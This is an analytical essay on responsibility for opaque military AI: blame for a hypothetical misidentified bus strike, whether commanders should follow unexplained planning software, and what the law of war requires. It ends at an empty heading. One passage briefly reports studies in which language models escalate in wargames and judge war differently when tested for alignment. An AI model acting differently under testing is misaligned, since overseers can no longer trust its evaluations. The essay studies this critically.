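Responsibility can be hard to assign because there are too many candidates for blame. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, and nearly 200 people died. As *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* recounts, the crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, somebody else had failed to check them, and the designers had left out lights that might have alerted the captain. Several people were responsible, and it was hard to work out how much each had contributed. This is called the problem of many hands, and it differs from a responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible. Kiener has argued that AI, too, creates an abundance of responsible people.

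Something close to a responsibility gap can arise when many people contribute to a harm and each contribution is small enough. Suppose a photographer at the manufacturer knew the training set contained few buses, but assumed the testers would check for this. The testers assumed the sales team would warn the army, and the sales team assumed "tested" meant tested on buses. Each assumption was reasonable, so it may be unfair to blame any one of these people for the deaths.

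We may still be able to blame the company. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, has the understanding and evidence to judge its options, and has the control to choose between them. Isaac Taylor applies this idea to the organisations that develop autonomous weapons. The manufacturer had the evidence even though no single employee did, and it could have required the three teams to share what they knew. The approach works less well for a loose chain of subcontractors who only exchange files, because they may not form a group that can judge or choose. It could also let individual managers avoid blame by shifting it to the company.

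Filler believes that any accountability gap results from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, and that the technology does not make one inevitable. Filler would assign responsibility in advance to developers for foreseeable design flaws, to operators for using the system sensibly in context, to commanders for authorising it, and to states for the laws and institutions that govern it. The model is the captain of a warship, who is responsible for a negligent collision even if she was asleep in her cabin.

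An institution can decide who must answer for an outcome, but it cannot make a careful person culpable by writing a rule. The navy could relieve the captain of command without showing that she had done anything wrong, even if she had trained her crew well and chosen a competent officer for the watch. Filler's claim is therefore convincing about accountability but not about blame. Matthias has also come to emphasise institutions. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

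### Four versions of the bus strike

How much opacity matters depends on what people did before the strike. In each version below, the classifier gives the bus a score of 0.93, the officer approves the strike, and the passengers die.

In the first version, the army rushed the classifier into service during an enemy offensive and never tested it on local roads. The commander who authorised it is to blame, along with any officials who knowingly allowed this, unless the emergency was so severe that using it was still the safest option. The officer shares the blame if she knew that nobody had tested it, but she has a good excuse if her superiors told her it had passed. Anyone could have predicted that an untested classifier would make mistakes, even though nobody could have predicted the score of 0.93. Opacity makes the commander's decision harder to defend, because an engineer could have checked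 a simple rule by reading it, but the army had to rely on testing to check a network.

In the second version, two patrols had reported a month earlier that the classifier was flagging buses on farm tracks as launchers. A staff officer read the reports, filed them and did nothing. He is to blame, and so is anyone else who knew about the fault and let the strikes continue. The officer at the screen is not to blame if nobody had warned her and she had no other reason to doubt the classifier. Opacity is no excuse here, because people could know that the classifier made this mistake without knowing why. Opacity may have made the fault harder to repair, since there was no line of code to correct, but the army could have stopped using the classifier on farm tracks the day it received the reports.

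In the third version, the army had tested the classifier on 3,000 different buses on local dirt roads without a single error, which suggests an error rate below about 1 in 1,000. The officer also had radio intercepts that pointed to a launcher nearby. But this bus was carrying steel pipes on its roof, and in the low sun its shadow looked like a launcher's. If the army was justified in using the classifier at all, these deaths may be nobody's fault. Opacity matters in this version because an engineer who could read the rule might have noticed that it relied on shadows. If a readable model would have worked almost as well, the army has to explain why it chose the network, and somebody may be to blame for that choice.

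Even if nobody is to blame, the army still owes the families an explanation and compensation, and it must try to prevent another strike like it. The army also loses its excuse once an inquiry has reported that pipes and shadows can fool the classifier. A commander who then ignores the report is in the same position as the staff officer who filed the warnings about farm tracks.

In the fourth version, the manufacturer's engineers had found that the classifier flagged four in ten buses on dirt roads, and a manager removed that page from the report before the sale. The manager and anyone who helped to hide the result are to blame. Sparrow himself says that manufacturers who disclose a system's limitations pass responsibility to those who deploy it, which suggests that manufacturers who conceal them do not. The army can plead that it was deceived, but only if it made reasonable checks of its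 own. At that error rate, the chance that the classifier would flag none of ten test buses on dirt roads is only 0.6 per cent, so even a small trial there would almost certainly have exposed the defect.

The manager benefited from two kinds of opacity, the company's secrecy and the network's unreadability. The army could not find the defect by inspecting the weights, so it relied more on the manufacturer's word.

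### What an inquiry has to prove

Investigators do not know at the start which version they are investigating. The third and fourth may look the same from outside, because in both a system with a good test report has made a surprising mistake. The manager in the fourth version is to blame even if no one ever finds the missing page, because responsibility depends on what people did and what they knew or should have known. Others need evidence to establish that these conditions were met.

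Much of the evidence about fault is outside the network, in emails, contracts, test reports and records of warnings. Berber and Srećković (2023), in *When something goes wrong*, point out that explaining how a system works does not automatically show who is responsible for a harmful decision. For example, a perfect account of how the network scored the bus would not show that a manager had removed a page.

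But an inquiry may need to understand the network to establish what caused the deaths. Suppose the manufacturer admits that it hid the problem with buses, but claims that glare on the camera lens caused this flag. If so, the concealment was still wrong, but it did not cause these deaths. Investigators could test the claim by removing the glare from the photograph and running the saved model again. If nobody saved the model, they may be unable to refute the manufacturer. Königs's reassurance that careless people would still have reason to fear blame is therefore incomplete, because opacity may prevent others from proving that their carelessness caused the harm.

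Better records would help, but Filler warns against confusing *traceability* with accountability. Traceability is the ability to use logs and records of a system's data to reconstruct how it reached an output. Accountability requires a person who must answer for the consequences. An army could have a complete log of the strike and still discipline nobody and tell the families nothing. A captain can also be accountable for a collision even if the ship's records were lost.

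Filler adds that AI systems can record what information people considered and which options they rejected, often more objectively than people remember it. For example, a log might show that the officer approved the strike four seconds after the flag appeared. That is useful evidence, but it could mislead an inquiry about who was most at fault, because the log would contain much about the last person to use the system and probably nothing about the manager who removed a page two years earlier.

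Identifying a culprit would not solve every problem of responsibility either. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps. In a *culpability* gap, nobody can fairly be blamed. In a *moral accountability* gap, people cannot explain their own actions to others, and in a *public accountability* gap, citizens cannot get an explanation from officials. An *active responsibility* gap arises when people who build or use a system are unaware of their duties, or are unable or unmotivated to fulfil them.

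In the fourth version, an inquiry could find the manager culpable even while the officer could not explain to the families why the bus had scored 0.93 and the army refused to publish the contract. Opacity contributes most directly to these failures to explain. Active responsibility matters earlier, while the deaths can still be prevented. The engineers who found that the classifier flagged four in ten buses did not need to know the cause to warn the army.

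## Should a commander follow advice that nobody can explain?

An officer who checks a flagged vehicle at least knows what a launcher looks like, but a commander may get advice that is harder to check. Planning software can propose a whole operation that may look like a blunder to everyone in the headquarters. If the software has usually been right before, the commander must choose between its advice and her own training. Simpson argues, starting with the example of a board game, that she may have a duty to follow the software.

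### A move that looked like a mistake

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A chess player has about 35 moves to choose from in a typical position, and a game lasts about 80 moves, so there are roughly 35<sup>80</sup>, or 10<sup>123</sup>, possible games. A Go player has about 250 moves to choose from, and a game lasts about 150 moves, which gives about 10<sup>360</sup> possible games, too many for any computer to work through. DeepMind's program AlphaGo used neural networks to guide its search for good moves, after learning from human games and from thousands of games against itself.

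In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where experts would not normally make that kind of move. AlphaGo estimated that a human would have played it one time in 10,000. Fan Hui, a European champion who was judging the match, at first thought that humans never play this move because it is bad, but he came to admire how it connected the stones already on the board. Later commentators judged that the move had won the game.

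Simpson calls this quality "unpredictable brilliance". He traces it partly to more practice than any human could get. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing 4.9 million games against itself, and it beat the original 100–0. AlphaGo also pursued the single goal of winning, so it would choose a 90 per cent chance of a narrow victory over an 89 per cent chance of a crushing one. Human players like a big lead, partly because it usually means they are winning, so they may overlook moves that give up territory for safety.

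In a similar case, an AI pilot beat a human 5–0 in simulated dogfights. It strongly favoured firing head-on as the two aircraft flew at each other. Human pilots avoid this shot, which is very difficult and so dangerous that the rules forbid it in training.

### From surprising advice to a duty to comply

Simpson expects planning software to surprise commanders in the same way. Suppose it recommends sending a tank into a town, where tanks are vulnerable to soldiers on foot. The software may have calculated that the streets are almost certainly empty and that a tank could reach a crucial bridge before the enemy finishes digging in. But the commander sees only the recommendation, and she cannot judge it by the usual principles of tactics because it contradicts them. According to Simpson, she can judge it only by how reliable the system's advice is in general, and the people who tested and approved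 the system are mainly responsible for establishing that.

Simpson therefore thinks that responsibility moves away from the commander, even though she gives the order. To show that a person can be in the loop without being responsible, he imagines a ship's defensive gun that must hit 1,000 incoming targets within five seconds. It fires only while an operator holds down a button. She has five thousandths of a second per target, so she approves every shot but cannot assess any of them. If the gun hits something it shouldn't, the navy could use her as a scapegoat, which he considers exploitative.

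Simpson believes that unexplained advice affects a commander's responsibility in the same way that speed affects an operator's. If she uses an approved system as instructed, she is not to blame for a bad result and cannot claim credit for a good one. The people who authorised the system may be to blame for a bad result, but if they also took proper care, nobody is. He foresees a "post-heroic era" in which nobody admires generals for their instinct.

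Some writers on medicine argue that patients may reasonably prefer a doctor they can talk to over a more accurate machine. Simpson replies that patients can accept a greater risk to themselves for the sake of an explanation, but commanders would be imposing that risk on soldiers and civilians. So if the army knows that the software's plan will achieve the objective better and at less risk, the commander must follow it.

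The comparison with the gun operator is weaker than it looks, because the operator only has time to press the button. A commander who gets a strange plan on Monday for an attack on Thursday can send a patrol into the town. Her position is more like the operator's when the enemy is already at the bridge. The duty to follow the plan also depends on the army *knowing* that it is better, which is much harder to establish in war than in Go.

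### What a game leaves out

Unlike war, Go has fixed rules, an agreed way to decide who won and a board that neither player can alter, and the players can repeat it as often as they like. War also involves hidden information, but this difference is less serious, since AI has beaten professionals at poker and at video games in which players cannot see everything their opponents do. Simpson concedes that "the enemy has a vote" in how a war goes, and the bigger problem is that nobody can practise a war against the real enemy.

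A planning system can fight millions of simulated battles, but it learns to beat the simulated enemy, which may not behave like a real one. If the simulator's programmers assumed that infantry run away when they see a tank, the system may learn to send tanks into towns, and its plan will look just as surprising as one based on superb intelligence. In Go, the simulator is the game itself, so a surprising move that wins in practice games is a good move. In war, a surprising plan may be brilliant or may exploit a mistake in the simulator, and the commander cannot tell which from its success in simulation.

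### Prediction and judgement

AlphaGo also never had to decide what counted as winning. In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. *Prediction* means filling in missing information, such as whether a vehicle is a launcher or whether an attack would succeed. *Judgement* means deciding how much each possible outcome matters. They class AlphaGo's victories as successes of prediction.

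Suppose software offers two plans for taking a bridge. Plan A has a 90 per cent chance of success and would kill an expected 60 civilians. Plan B has an 85 per cent chance and would kill an expected 5. If the bridge is worth *V* civilian lives, Plan A is better only if its extra chance of success is worth more than its extra deaths:

0.05 × *V* > 55, so *V* > 1,100

The software can supply the percentages and the expected deaths, but however accurate its predictions are, a person must still judge whether the bridge is worth 1,100 lives. Refusing to weigh the bridge against lives, as many people would, is also a judgement. If a programmer told the software only to maximise the chance of taking the bridge, it would recommend Plan A, and the programmer would have made the judgement without ever seeing the town. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of language models on military decisions, warns that systems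 rewarded for enemy casualties or captured ground may repeat the errors of wars of attrition.

Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that cheap prediction makes judgement more valuable, much as cheap bread increases the demand for butter. They expect machines to do best where data are plentiful and people can settle the judgement in advance:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Judgement settled in advance** | Machines do well: logistics, administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
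| **Judgement difficult** | People and machines together: intelligence, planning | People do better: strategy, command |

Simpson's duty to comply fits the top left of the table, where someone has already decided what matters and the system has enough data to predict it. But he applies it to campaign plans, which belong in the bottom row. An enemy can also move a task to another part of the table by changing the problem, as Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a clever opponent to do.

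Better prediction may not always make judgement more valuable, however. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019), which sets out the economic theory behind this argument, found that it does so only as long as judgement is not too difficult. A commander who cannot work out what the bridge is worth gains little from a more precise forecast. A CSIS commentary adds that machine prediction and human judgement will be hard to separate in practice. For example, staff may see only the three plans that the software ranked highest, and that ranking already depends on an assumption about how much civilian deaths matter.

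### What planning software can do now

The table dates from 2020, and planning software has improved a lot since. The U.S. Air Force has tested it in a series of experiments called DASH. In the second, in 2025, the software produced attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but Breaking Defense (2025) reported that not all of the plans would have worked. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as people after only two weeks of development.

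The third experiment had better results. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the software made plans in under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their plans met that standard. This compares the best system with typical human performance, but the gap is large. If a commander always preferred her staff's plans because she understood them, about half the plans she chose from would fail the standard.

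These figures support relying on software for ordinary plans. They are weaker evidence for relying on it for anything like AlphaGo's move 37. If assessors call a plan valid when it follows accepted tactics, they may reject a brilliant plan that departs from those tactics, as the experts at first rejected move 37. A plan rated valid may also lose, because the enemy can respond to it.

AI systems can also produce options faster than a commander can review them. In the second experiment, two companies' systems each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A commander who spent one minute on each solution to a single problem would need five hours. In practice, she would have to let software discard most of them, so it would make many choices that she never saw.

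Wargames with language models raise doubts about relying on the models for larger decisions. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries with a long and bitter border dispute. They say nobody knows yet why AI escalates. An army may therefore be unable to tell whether a model's aggressive advice comes from the situation, the model's training or the way someone set up the game. The title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) names a further problem. If a model's judgements about war depend on the kind of test it is taking, its test results are a poor guide to its advice in a crisis.

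Headquarters are adopting such software anyway. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) notes that NATO declared its version of the Maven system fully operational in August 2026, after NATO headquarters used it in exercises to speed up decisions.

### A good record on ordinary plans

Suppose an army tries a planning system in 100 exercises. Its plans succeed 80 times, while the staff's own plans usually succeed 70 times in 100. It seems obvious that the commander should follow the software. But the record may look like this once someone separates the plans that surprised the staff from those that didn't:

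| Software's plans | Number | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90 | 76 | 84% |
| Surprising | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| All | 100 | 80 | 80% |

If the staff's plans succeed 70 per cent of the time in both kinds of exercise, a commander who follows the ordinary plans and rejects the surprising ones can expect about 83 successes, more than if she complied every time. If nine of the ten surprising plans had succeeded instead, those would be the ones most worth following. The general reliability that Simpson describes is 80 per cent in the first case and higher in the second, but she cannot tell from either overall figure whether to follow a surprising plan. Surprising plans, like the buses in the classifier's tests, are also too rare to prove much. Four successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 12 to 74 per cent.

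Moving responsibility to the people who approved the system doesn't solve this, because they have the same table. They can ask for more evidence. *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* (Wargaming Weekly, 2026) reports that the US Marine Corps has held a tournament between people and AI. Organisers of such events could record how each surprising plan turned out, but that evidence would still be about Marines playing the enemy.

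Simpson adds in a footnote that even afterwards nobody can know whether the software's plan was less risky than the alternative, because the army never tried the alternative. This is true of a single battle, but it is equally true of a human general's plan. For small, frequent decisions, such as routes for supply convoys, an army could follow the software on randomly chosen days and compare the losses, but it can't do that with invasions.

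### Checking a plan without knowing where it came from

Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, accept that commanders will face advice they cannot understand. They compare this to Ulysses Grant's 1863 campaign against Vicksburg in the American Civil War. Grant proposed to leave his supply lines behind and march between two enemy forces. His subordinate William Sherman thought the plan reckless but obeyed, and Vicksburg fell. The example is of limited help because people remember Grant's plan for having worked. Sherman could also ask Grant what he would do if the enemy cut him off, and he knew that Grant would be marching with the army.

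Hill and Blair doubt that explanations can help. They suggest that the more creative a plan is, the harder it will be to understand, and that software may produce a comforting story unrelated to how it produced the plan, much as parents tell children that Santa Claus brought their presents. They propose borrowing a practice from artillery, where crews fire only if independent calculations of the aim agree. Several separately built AI systems would work on the same problem, and the plan would go to the commander if their answers agreed. Otherwise, people would investigate.

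This helps less if the systems share their errors, as classifiers trained on the same photographs may. If each of three systems approves a bad plan one time in ten, independently of the others, all three will approve it only one time in a thousand. But if all three learned from exercises with the same mistake about infantry, and the mistake matters in one plan in 20, they will be wrong together at least that often. Requiring agreement could also filter out the plans that Hill and Blair hope for. Three good Go programs, asked separately for a move, might not all have found move 37. It would be more useful to give the other systems the surprising plan and ask them to defeat it.

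The commander can do something similar herself. Hill and Blair are right that software may give a wrong account of its own calculations, but she mainly wants to know whether the plan is good, and people can check the plan's assumptions about the world. The tank plan depends on there being no enemy infantry in the town. If a patrol finds infantry there, the plan is bad, however the software arrived at it. If the patrol finds none, a plan that looked absurd begins to make sense. Fan Hui's change of mind about move 37 shows the same thing. Once more stones were on the board, people could see how the move connected them without tracing AlphaGo's calculations.

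This also answers Simpson's reply about medicine. Learning what a plan depends on may save soldiers' lives, so a commander who asks is not risking those lives for the comfort of an explanation. Simpson's account still requires her to confirm that the system suits the situation before she complies, and she can't do that well if nobody will tell her that it assumes empty streets.

### Judgement that runs out

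Simpson's commander hands over one of her hardest decisions, but Wood and Rebera would have her hand over easier ones so that she can make the hard ones properly. They think good judgement means noticing what is important in a situation, and that no rulebook can capture it. One of their examples is that many soldiers have hesitated to shoot an enemy who was bathing or enjoying the sun, even though he was a lawful target. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, retells a similar story from the former soldier Paul Scharre. An Afghan girl herding goats circled his sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. A machine might have classed her as a combatant and fired, but neither Scharre nor his comrades treated her as a target.

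Wood and Rebera add that if people could write these abilities down as rules, engineers would probably have built them into machines already. This is a weak argument against machine learning, since nobody wrote down the classifier's rule for recognising a launcher either. A current language model given a description of the girl might well identify her as a child. A safer argument is that nobody has shown that machines can reliably detect such things in circumstances outside their training, and that a machine cannot be held responsible for what it misses.

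The more original part of Wood and Rebera's argument is that judgement is a limited resource. Tiredness, stress and too many decisions use it up, and then people overlook things. An experienced commander may use little of it on a decision that would exhaust a beginner. By default, they say, a commander should not use an opaque system. She should consider one only if she would otherwise run out of judgement before making the decisions that need it, and if simpler systems or other people cannot take over the work.

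They describe a commander watching an enemy mobilise. She can cope for now, but if the enemy opens a second front or sabotages her rear areas, she will have too much to decide. She could let software sort the incoming intelligence, or have it launch interceptors whenever a preset trigger is met. She could even let it find and attack targets on its own, but only incoming missiles and drones. Each option spares her a different amount of judgement and carries a different risk.

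They imagine a meter that reads 100 when the commander is fresh and 0 when she can no longer judge reliably. By their test, if she delegated anything and the meter is not near 0 at the end of the day, she delegated too early. This rule is too strict, because she has to prepare for attacks that may not come. Suppose her known tasks will use 70 points, 30 of them on intercepting missiles, and there is an even chance of a second front that would use another 50. If she delegates nothing and the second front opens, she needs 120 points and has only 100. If she delegates interception, she needs 90 with a second front and 40 without one. On a quiet day she then finishes with 60 points left, so the rule counts her decision as a mistake, although it would have been rash not to delegate.

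Nobody has a real meter for fatigue, and tired people are poor judges of how tired they are. Wood and Rebera recognise that choosing what to delegate also takes judgement, and they want superiors to take the choice away from subordinates who are unfit to make it. An army could also make more of these choices in advance. If the commander sets the triggers for her interceptors after a night's sleep, she won't have to decide how far to trust an opaque system when she is least able to judge.

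### Users or handlers?

To use an opaque system well, soldiers need some way to tell when it will fail. Wood argues that explanations are much more useful to the engineers who design and repair a system than to the soldiers who use it. Once a fully autonomous weapon is on its way, nobody is there to read its explanations. If a person is supervising, a short explanation may leave out the detail that matters, and nobody has time to read a long one in combat. He also fears that armies will treat explanations as a "check box" and send out people who barely know the system, on the grounds that they can read the screen.

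Wood would rather train soldiers the way the army trains dog handlers. Nobody can see into a dog's mind, but a good handler knows when the dog is likely to misbehave. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing by his Labrador, Buddy. One means Buddy is looking for a place to relieve himself, and another, a little faster and more frantic, means he knows there is food nearby and hopes to reach it first. Wood could write this down for a stranger, but the stranger wouldn't know what the sniffing was faster and more frantic than. An animal psychologist may understand dogs in general better than Wood does and still be worse at predicting Buddy.

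In his later paper, Wood describes the handler's role throughout the system's life. Handlers should be present while engineers train the system, to see what data it learns from and what mistakes it makes. They should also try to trick and break it. In the field, they decide when to let it act and are responsible for what it does. Afterwards, they help the technicians find out what went wrong and have a say in retraining.

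Much of this is good advice whether or not AI resembles a dog. An officer who had spent a week trying to fool the bus classifier would probably have discovered the problem with dirt roads. But a handler's feel for a dog depends on conditions that software may not provide. A dog gives signs that its handler can read, whereas a classifier's score of 0.93 looks the same whether the vehicle is a bus or a launcher. The handler also finds out at once when the dog is wrong, while an officer may never learn what was in the vehicle she destroyed. Finally, a dog is the same animal from one month to the next, but engineers can retrain a classifier, and an officer may still trust a feel for it that she developed on the previous version.

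Wood acknowledges that faults can spread through networked software in a way that a dog's bad habits cannot, and that handlers may become too attached. He mentions a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot, although armies buy such robots to spare people those risks. It would also be unfair to blame a handler for a defect that the manufacturer had hidden.

### Opening the black box

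Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), who write from experience of developing military AI for the Dutch armed forces, argue in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* that armies need to clearly understand how their AI works. They say companies often keep their methods secret for fear of losing a commercial advantage. They propose contracts that let trusted government partners inspect a system while keeping it closed to the market. They also want armies to employ enough experts of their own to judge what companies tell them.

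One of their examples concerns planning methods that assume a small change in circumstances makes only a small change in the result. If such a system has records of lorries weighing 10, 20 and 30 tonnes crossing a bridge, it will predict that a 40-tonne lorry will cross a little more slowly, even if the bridge collapses at 35 tonnes. Even without following the mathematics, a commander who knows about this assumption can look for bridges, river levels and ceasefires, where things change suddenly.

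Most of Wood's objections don't apply to an explanation of this kind, because a commander can learn it before the battle and it covers every plan the system makes. His objections are strongest against explanations of single outputs that soldiers must read under fire. Lindelauf and Meerveld acknowledge that explanations of object detection often get worse when conditions differ from those in training, and they leave open what kind of explanation a commander needs. Wood accepts that explanations may help a handler who already knows the system well, but he thinks they could also dull her instincts, and he calls for experiments to find out.

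The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Both want people who know their systems well, and both doubt that an army can buy AI and simply switch it on. They disagree about what to do first with limited time and money. Inspection seems the better first step for a system that changes every few weeks, because an inspector can examine the new version before anyone has had time to get to know it. If a system is stable and gives its operators quick feedback, Wood's handlers may learn things that no inspector would find.

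### What reliance does to the commander

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist whom Wood and Rebera cite on human control, argues that working with AI weapon systems gradually takes away the room people need to act as moral agents. If so, even good advice may do harm over time. A commander who sees targets already sorted and scored may stop asking whether to kill these people and ask only whether the score is high enough.

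Wood and Rebera are also concerned that commanders will always delegate first to the system that saves the most effort, and will lose the skill it replaces. They admit that they have no sure way to prevent this. They hope that people who give up technical skills will develop their character and judgement instead, but this seems optimistic if officers used to learn judgement by doing the delegated task. Young officers who have never chosen a target without a score will later have to decide, as senior officers, how far to trust the scores.

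The worry is especially awkward for Simpson because his commander must still recognise when a situation does not suit the system, perhaps after two years in which following its advice was nearly always correct. There is little direct evidence of how quickly this ability fades, since most experiments on AI advice last minutes or, at most, months. An army could find out by having its commanders plan some exercises with the software switched off and comparing these plans with those they made before they had it.

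## What does the law of war require a commander to know and explain?

A commander who relies on opaque software still has her own legal duties. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law (IHL), consists of treaties and customs that limit how parties to an armed conflict may fight. Most of the rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but many of its rules bind them as customary law.

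Before an attack, these rules mostly require a prediction of what a weapon will do and reasonable grounds for using it. None of them mentions neural networks or requires anyone to explain an algorithm. Only the duty to investigate after an attack comes close to requiring an explanation of what a system did.

### Before a weapon enters service

Under Article 36 of the protocol, a state that develops or buys a new weapon must determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers check, among other things, whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can aim it at a specific military target or limit its effects as the law requires. *Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and Van Engers, 2021) gives the example of the M-87 Orkan rocket. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered it indiscriminate because the forces that fired it at Zagreb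 could not direct it at particular targets in the city.

This review requires a prediction. Kwik and Van Engers note that no weapon has ever been perfectly accurate, and that one malfunction does not make a weapon unlawful. But they think a weapon is unlawful if there is more than a remote possibility that it will behave in a way nobody could foresee. No treaty specifies how many errors are too many. In an article for the Lieber Institute, William Boothby, a former legal officer in the Royal Air Force, expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to set a threshold for each use, with near certainty required for decisions about nuclear weapons.

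A review covers only the circumstances in which the state intends to use the weapon. If reviewers approved the bus classifier for a closed military road, an army that wants to use it on farm tracks needs new legal advice. Retraining causes a similar problem, because the reviewers' evidence is about weights that the army no longer uses. A state can freeze the model or repeat the tests each time it retrains.

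It is also unclear whether Article 36 requires a review of the bus classifier. The article applies to weapons and to "means or methods of warfare", and Horowitz and Kahn deny that decision-support systems are weapons. A state that read the article narrowly could review the software when it guides a missile but not when it advises an officer. That distinction would be hard to defend, because a wrong label could kill the passengers in either case.

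### Verifying the target

Article 57 requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, to choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances. The officer therefore needs reasonable grounds for her decision, and she must make a real effort to get them.

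Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that a commander can hardly verify a target flagged on a screen if she does not know what information produced the recommendation or how the system weighed it. This is too strong when an officer can check by looking, since anyone with a clear picture can recognise a bus by its row of windows without knowing anything about the classifier. The argument is more convincing when nobody can check by looking, as when software rates a phone's owner seven out of ten for membership of an enemy army. An officer who does not know that the rating came from one mistranslated message might confirm it with the same message, which would not verify it.

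With an autonomous weapon, nobody verifies the target when it strikes. The ICRC therefore treats the attack as beginning when a person activates the weapon. That person must judge in advance whether every strike it might carry out would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as it is active. Suppose a weapon that uses the classifier patrols a road for six hours while 240 civilian vehicles pass. If it wrongly flags 2 per cent of them, its user should expect about five strikes on civilians. Cutting the patrol to half an hour leaves 20 vehicles, but the chance of hitting at least one is still about one in three, so the user would also have to close the road.

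Some mistakes would remain even if everyone understood the software. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but returns to carrying civilians before the strike. A weapon could identify this bus correctly and still attack it unlawfully, because the bus has lost its military role without changing its appearance. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

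### When there is doubt

Article 50 requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about their status. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for objects that normally have a civilian use, such as houses and schools. Fighting would be impossible if every slight doubt counted, and the ICRC describes the test as whether there are enough indications, in the particular situation, to warrant an attack.

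The law sets no percentage for how much doubt requires an officer to hold fire, and the classifier's score doesn't measure legal doubt. When 97 of every 100 flagged vehicles are launchers, a flag may be strong evidence. On ordinary roads, where launchers are rare, about half of the same classifier's flags are wrong. An officer who knows this has a serious doubt about each flagged vehicle, and must hold fire unless something else resolves it. She needs to know how often the classifier's flags are right on this road, but not why it makes mistakes. If the army never told her, she may not realise there is any doubt.

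Whether soldiers may lawfully attack a person can depend on facts that no camera records. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. If he means to sell them, he remains protected from attack. If he is taking them to help the enemy, he may be directly participating in hostilities, in which case soldiers can lawfully attack him for as long as he does so. Even a perfect account of how software processed video of the theft would not reveal which he intended.

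### Weighing harm to civilians

The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack, even on a military target, if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". A commander must therefore predict the harm and the advantage, then make a value judgement about whether the harm would be excessive. Sullivan cites Canada's view that a commander needs an honest and reasonable expectation that the attack will contribute to the military aim, and Germany's view that abstract calculations of military advantage are impossible. He fears that opaque software will weigh harm against advantage in ways the commander cannot see. An army can reduce this danger by using software to estimate how many people are nearby and leaving the weighing to the commander.

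The classifier's error rate may also matter here. Suppose a strike on a real launcher would kill 2 bystanders, and that every wrong flag is a bus with 30 people on board. If 97 per cent of flags are correct, the expected number of civilian deaths per strike is:

0.97 × 2 + 0.03 × 30 = 2.84

If only half the targets are correct, the average is 16 deaths per strike. A commander who left out the mistaken targets would expect 2 deaths per strike on the same roads. That is a reason to count them here, although one could object that they belong under the duty to verify and should not count again.

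The prediction is harder for an autonomous weapon because the user does not know where or when it will strike. The weapon might find the same tank in an empty field or next to a market. The ICRC adds that the military advantage can also change, since destroying a tank may matter a great deal in the morning but very little after the battle has moved on.

### What the commander knew at the time

Courts judge these decisions on the information commanders had when they made them. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried the German general Lothar Rendulic, whose troops had devastated northern Norway as they retreated in 1944. He had believed that Soviet forces were close behind him. The judges thought the destruction had not been necessary, but they acquitted him on that charge because it could have seemed necessary to him at the time.

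This rule does not protect a commander who ignores information she has. In the case of Stanislav Galić, the Yugoslav tribunal assessed disproportionate attacks by asking what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. The officer in the bus case can therefore rely on the test report she received, even if the manufacturer had secretly removed a page, but she can't defend herself by saying she never opened a warning about buses.

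Boothby argues that commanders may assume that a system issued by their state is lawful, as long as they respect any limits on its use. A good review can therefore make a commander's job much easier. Kwik and Van Engers want reviewers to turn the weaknesses they find into short, concrete instructions. During an operation, "Do not use on roads with a bus route" would help a commander more than a technical explanation of the network.

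Under this rule, however, the less an army finds out about its classifier, the more easily its officers can say that they did not know. The law can prevent this only by also making someone responsible for finding out, which is why the weapons review matters.

### Investigating afterwards

States must respond to violations. Kwik and Van Engers distinguish two parts of this duty. *Suppression* covers everything a state can do to prevent violations or stop them from happening again, including investigations, discipline and changes to its instructions. *Repression* is the criminal prosecution of "grave breaches", the most serious violations.

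The duty of suppression comes closest to requiring an explanation. An army that does not know why its classifier flagged a bus will struggle to correct the fault, which every copy of the classifier will share. But Kwik and Van Engers allow that an army may instead withdraw a weapon it cannot fix. The duty is to prevent a similar strike, so an army needs an explanation mainly if it wants to keep using the classifier. Some weapons also destroy themselves when they hit a target, so investigators may have nothing to examine unless the weapon transmitted its records first.

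### When does a mistake become a war crime?

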